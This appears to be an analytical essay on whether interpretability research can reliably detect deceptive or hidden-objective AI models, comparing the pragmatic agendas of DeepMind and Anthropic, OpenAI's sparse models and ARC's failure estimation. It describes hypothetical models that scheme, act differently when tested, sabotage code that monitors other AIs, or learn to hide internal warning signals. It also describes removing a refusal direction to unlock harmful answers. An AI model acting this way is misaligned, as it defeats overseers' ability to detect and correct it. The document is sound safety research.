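| 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 92% | 0.1% |

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found nearly everything, but a positive report is informative even when the search misses most objectives, provided that false alarms are rare. False alarms may not be rare in interpretability. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar false discoveries in AI, where several methods, including causal ones, can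 produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every finding against a specific alternative explanation and stating how uncertain the result is.

Investigators can follow up a report of a suspicious feature by changing the feature or rewriting the prompt, and they can drop the hypothesis if the model's behaviour does not fit it. They have no such lead to test when a search finds nothing.

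In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. The suggestion is sound in principle, but even the best replacement for Anthropic's research model produced the same token as the original only half the time on harder predictions.

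When Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda, he summed up Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer of defence among several. He also suggests that developers could improve behavioural methods, such as questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistencies. He is not very confident about his forecast, partly because AI systems may do a lot of interpretability research themselves.

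One commenter argued that tests on model organisms may undervalue internal evidence, because companies train commercial models much harder to sound friendly than researchers train model organisms, so what a commercial model says may be a worse guide to its aims. *AuditBench* gives this argument only limited support. Stricter training against confession weakened the black-box tools but did not make the white-box tools useful.

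### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that progress, both its own and other people's, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders left persistent errors, and self-repair confounded the results of interventions. Models had also begun to work over many turns and use outside tools, which made their behaviour much harder to trace.

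The team now starts with a goal for making future AI safer, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model where success would count as progress towards the goal. For this goal, they could take a model that behaves better when it detects a likely test and try to remove the effect of that detection. They would also have to check that any change in behaviour was not just a side effect of their intervention.

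They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet's internals, but it was enough to make the model's test results more informative.

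Google DeepMind accepts that the project to steer Sonnet was not mechanistic interpretability, although it used skills that interpretability researchers have. Steering did little to explain how Sonnet chose its actions. Developers can benefit from access to a model's internals even when the model stays almost as opaque as before.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders persuaded it that it needed proxy tasks. For the first half of 2024 it mostly tried to improve reconstruction and sparsity scores, which taught it little about whether the method was useful. It learned much more once it tried practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the autoencoders were useful mainly for suggesting unexpected hypotheses.

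Nanda also sees a role for carefully explaining a model's behavior. For example, a model might put a serious security flaw into code that monitors other AI systems, either as sabotage or by mistake. He doubts that people will respond properly unless researchers can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. Researchers might find the answer without studying the model's internals, and his team is happy to use whichever method works.

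### What practical tasks could miss

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers who take this approach can end up doing the extra work of studying a model's internals while colleagues judge them against simpler methods that avoid it. The post also argues that the projects that raise scores will be the ones that survive, because a higher score is easier to recognize than an understanding of a mechanism. Its example is the NLA, which can confabulate and doesn't show which part of the activation produced which claim.

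Google DeepMind had already answered part of this objection by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as a blind audit does. Researchers can also use a proposed mechanism to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop an unwanted behaviour, then test the prediction. The team still warns that people can optimise for a task until it no longer measures what they care about. For example, a lie detector that catches only models writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly designed test but miss strategic deception.

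The answer is convincing if researchers choose tasks that distinguish understanding from luck. Karvonen and colleagues did this by testing whether tools helped predict the effect of editing a prompt. NLAs would have looked much better on a benchmark that only measured whether their text mentioned the right subject. The danger described in the forum post is therefore real, but good tests can detect it.

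Another objection, raised by a researcher in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will help. The researcher gave the example of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories once they had them, let alone beforehand. The researcher feared that people who work only on plans with a clear benefit within ten years will give up on discoveries that could solve the problem. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risks from AI even if they never solve the whole problem.

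The DeepMind team lets its researchers follow their curiosity in a promising setting without a fixed task, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would test what they have found. If there isn't one, they try something else. The team thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and that feedback makes each step faster.

The evidence on practical return is mixed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases in which studying networks helped researchers build better networks. For instance, the discovery of the two-head circuit that continues repeated text helped them design better models of a different type. Curiosity had practical returns in these cases, although better models are not necessarily easier to understand. A two-week limit might have saved DeepMind months of work on autoencoder scores, but Cammarata studied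 neurons for many months before reaching his conclusions. Shone and Dunlap have since shown that single neurons can help auditors.

### Anthropic's change of agenda

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to focus on explaining networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how those parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, and turning its internal activity into text more manageable.

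Lindsey also gives reasons that come from safety work. Anthropic needs to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape future models. After the cybersecurity incidents, it also had to find the causes of the models' behaviour and explain them to the public. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability, though rerunning the models with altered prompts did more to answer them in those cases.

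His other main reason is that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide. If so, the simplest baseline is getting worse, and an interpretability tool could become more useful without improving. Suppose an investigator who reads a model's reasoning tests an average of 6 wrong causes before finding the right one, and an interpretability tool cuts this to 5. If the next model writes down less of its reasoning and the average without the tool rises to 9, the same tool saves 4 tests instead of 1. This assumes the tool works as well on the new model, which would need to be checked.

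The team now works mainly on monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, and some people at Anthropic are still trying to read networks in full. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network as people read a computer program. They trained a one-layer model and studied the connections between its features. Some connections look important only because many features share a limited number of dimensions, and these connections either do nothing useful or make the model worse. If researchers could identify and remove them, the remaining connections might show the circuits the model actually uses.

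### The case for fuller understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people have been too quick to write off this kind of work. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing its values. Each experiment provides a little information and can easily mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know she had made. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, for example when developers suspect it of scheming against them.

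He also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models, which may be very different from today's. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works cannot tell when the fix will fail. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict which changes to a model would break it.

Gao's main evidence comes from weight-sparse models, which OpenAI trained from scratch with most of their weights set to zero. Each part then has few connections, so researchers have less to trace. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and does not explain the MLP blocks. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, OpenAI found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a researcher can often understand fully in a day. It also tested these circuits more strictly, by replacing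 everything outside them with average values from all the training data rather than only from examples of the task.

OpenAI has made impressive progress in explaining its small sparse models, but it trained them to be easier to interpret, so the results don't show that ordinary models contain equally simple circuits. Gao accepts that the method itself cannot scale to the most capable models. He hopes researchers can first build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, an early language model, and use what they learn to build larger ones. They might also be able to connect a sparse model to a small part of an existing one.

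Gao also rejects the claim that ambitious work lacks good feedback. In one test, researchers use their explanations of features to predict activations, then replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. Gao says every current method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Researchers can therefore measure future improvements, but the zero scores also show how far they are from a full explanation.

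A commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argued that being certain of any answer requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing the whole model in detail. The commenter saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable. Another commenter pointed to a practical difference. When developers train a model against an internal warning signal, the model may learn to hide the signal. If they understood the cause, they could correct the cause instead.

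Cammarata's work gives those who want to understand models more fully another reason for hope. In 2023 an OpenAI project he had started could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata now finds a clear main job for roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in a modern model. The measures differ, so the increase does not show how much models have changed. Newsroom America notes that *MIT Technology Review* found both praise and scepticism for his essay. But according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

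### Estimating failures that tests would never find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it aims to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. One reason to do this is that a catastrophic failure may be too rare to appear in testing. Researchers could instead try to estimate its probability from the network's structure.

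In a hypothetical case, a model might fail only when three features are active together, each of which is active on one input in a thousand. If the features are independent, the model fails on one input in a billion. A tester who runs a million random inputs has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but she could estimate the failure rate with far fewer inputs by measuring each feature's frequency and multiplying the three.

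The calculation is badly wrong if the features are not independent. If all three are always active together, the model fails on one input in a thousand, a million times more often than she estimated. A good estimate therefore has to account for how the network connects its features. Such an estimate could give developers grounds to rule out a fault even if nobody could follow the calculation.

ARC has organised much of its recent research around the Matching Sampling Principle, which says roughly that an estimate based on a network's structure should be able to do at least as well as running the network on random inputs with the same computing power. Hilton describes work on simple networks with random weights. Trained language models are much harder, so ARC's programme has yet to produce a tool that developers can use on them. But it addresses the part of the problem where a search that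 finds nothing helps least.

### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey centres on this question. They think mechanistic interpretability might improve evaluation, prediction and control, but say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They treat interpretability as one safety method among many, and want developers to use its evidence together with behavioural evidence.

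They also think the field needs common standards, and propose a framework for assessing claims on five dimensions. They cite recent work that calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. Their causal tests include necessity (a behaviour stops when researchers remove a component) and sufficiency (the component can produce the behaviour). Researchers should check both because a component can have backups, as the name-mover heads in GPT-2 do.

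In their survey, Barez and colleagues do not choose between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. They also cover research on how models change during training, on models that explain themselves and on automating the analysis. The open problems they list include when people need mechanistic understanding at all, and how well a proxy task represents the problem researchers care about. Defenders of the pragmatic approach have most reason to worry about the second question, because they rely on proxy tasks to show progress.

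Interpretability also carries risks. Money and researchers devoted to it are not available for other safety work. Its findings can help attackers as well as defenders. After researchers found a direction in activations that controls refusals, anyone with a model's weights could remove it and get the model to answer harmful requests. A tool that works in the laboratory can also fail when developers rely on it in real use.

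Partial or mistaken understanding can also produce false confidence. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of models had a hidden objective and the search detected 40 per cent of those objectives, so a model still had a 6.3 per cent chance of having one after the search found nothing. A developer who wrongly believed that the search detected 95 per cent would put that chance at about 0.6 per cent, and might release a model that was eleven times as likely to have a hidden objective as she thought.
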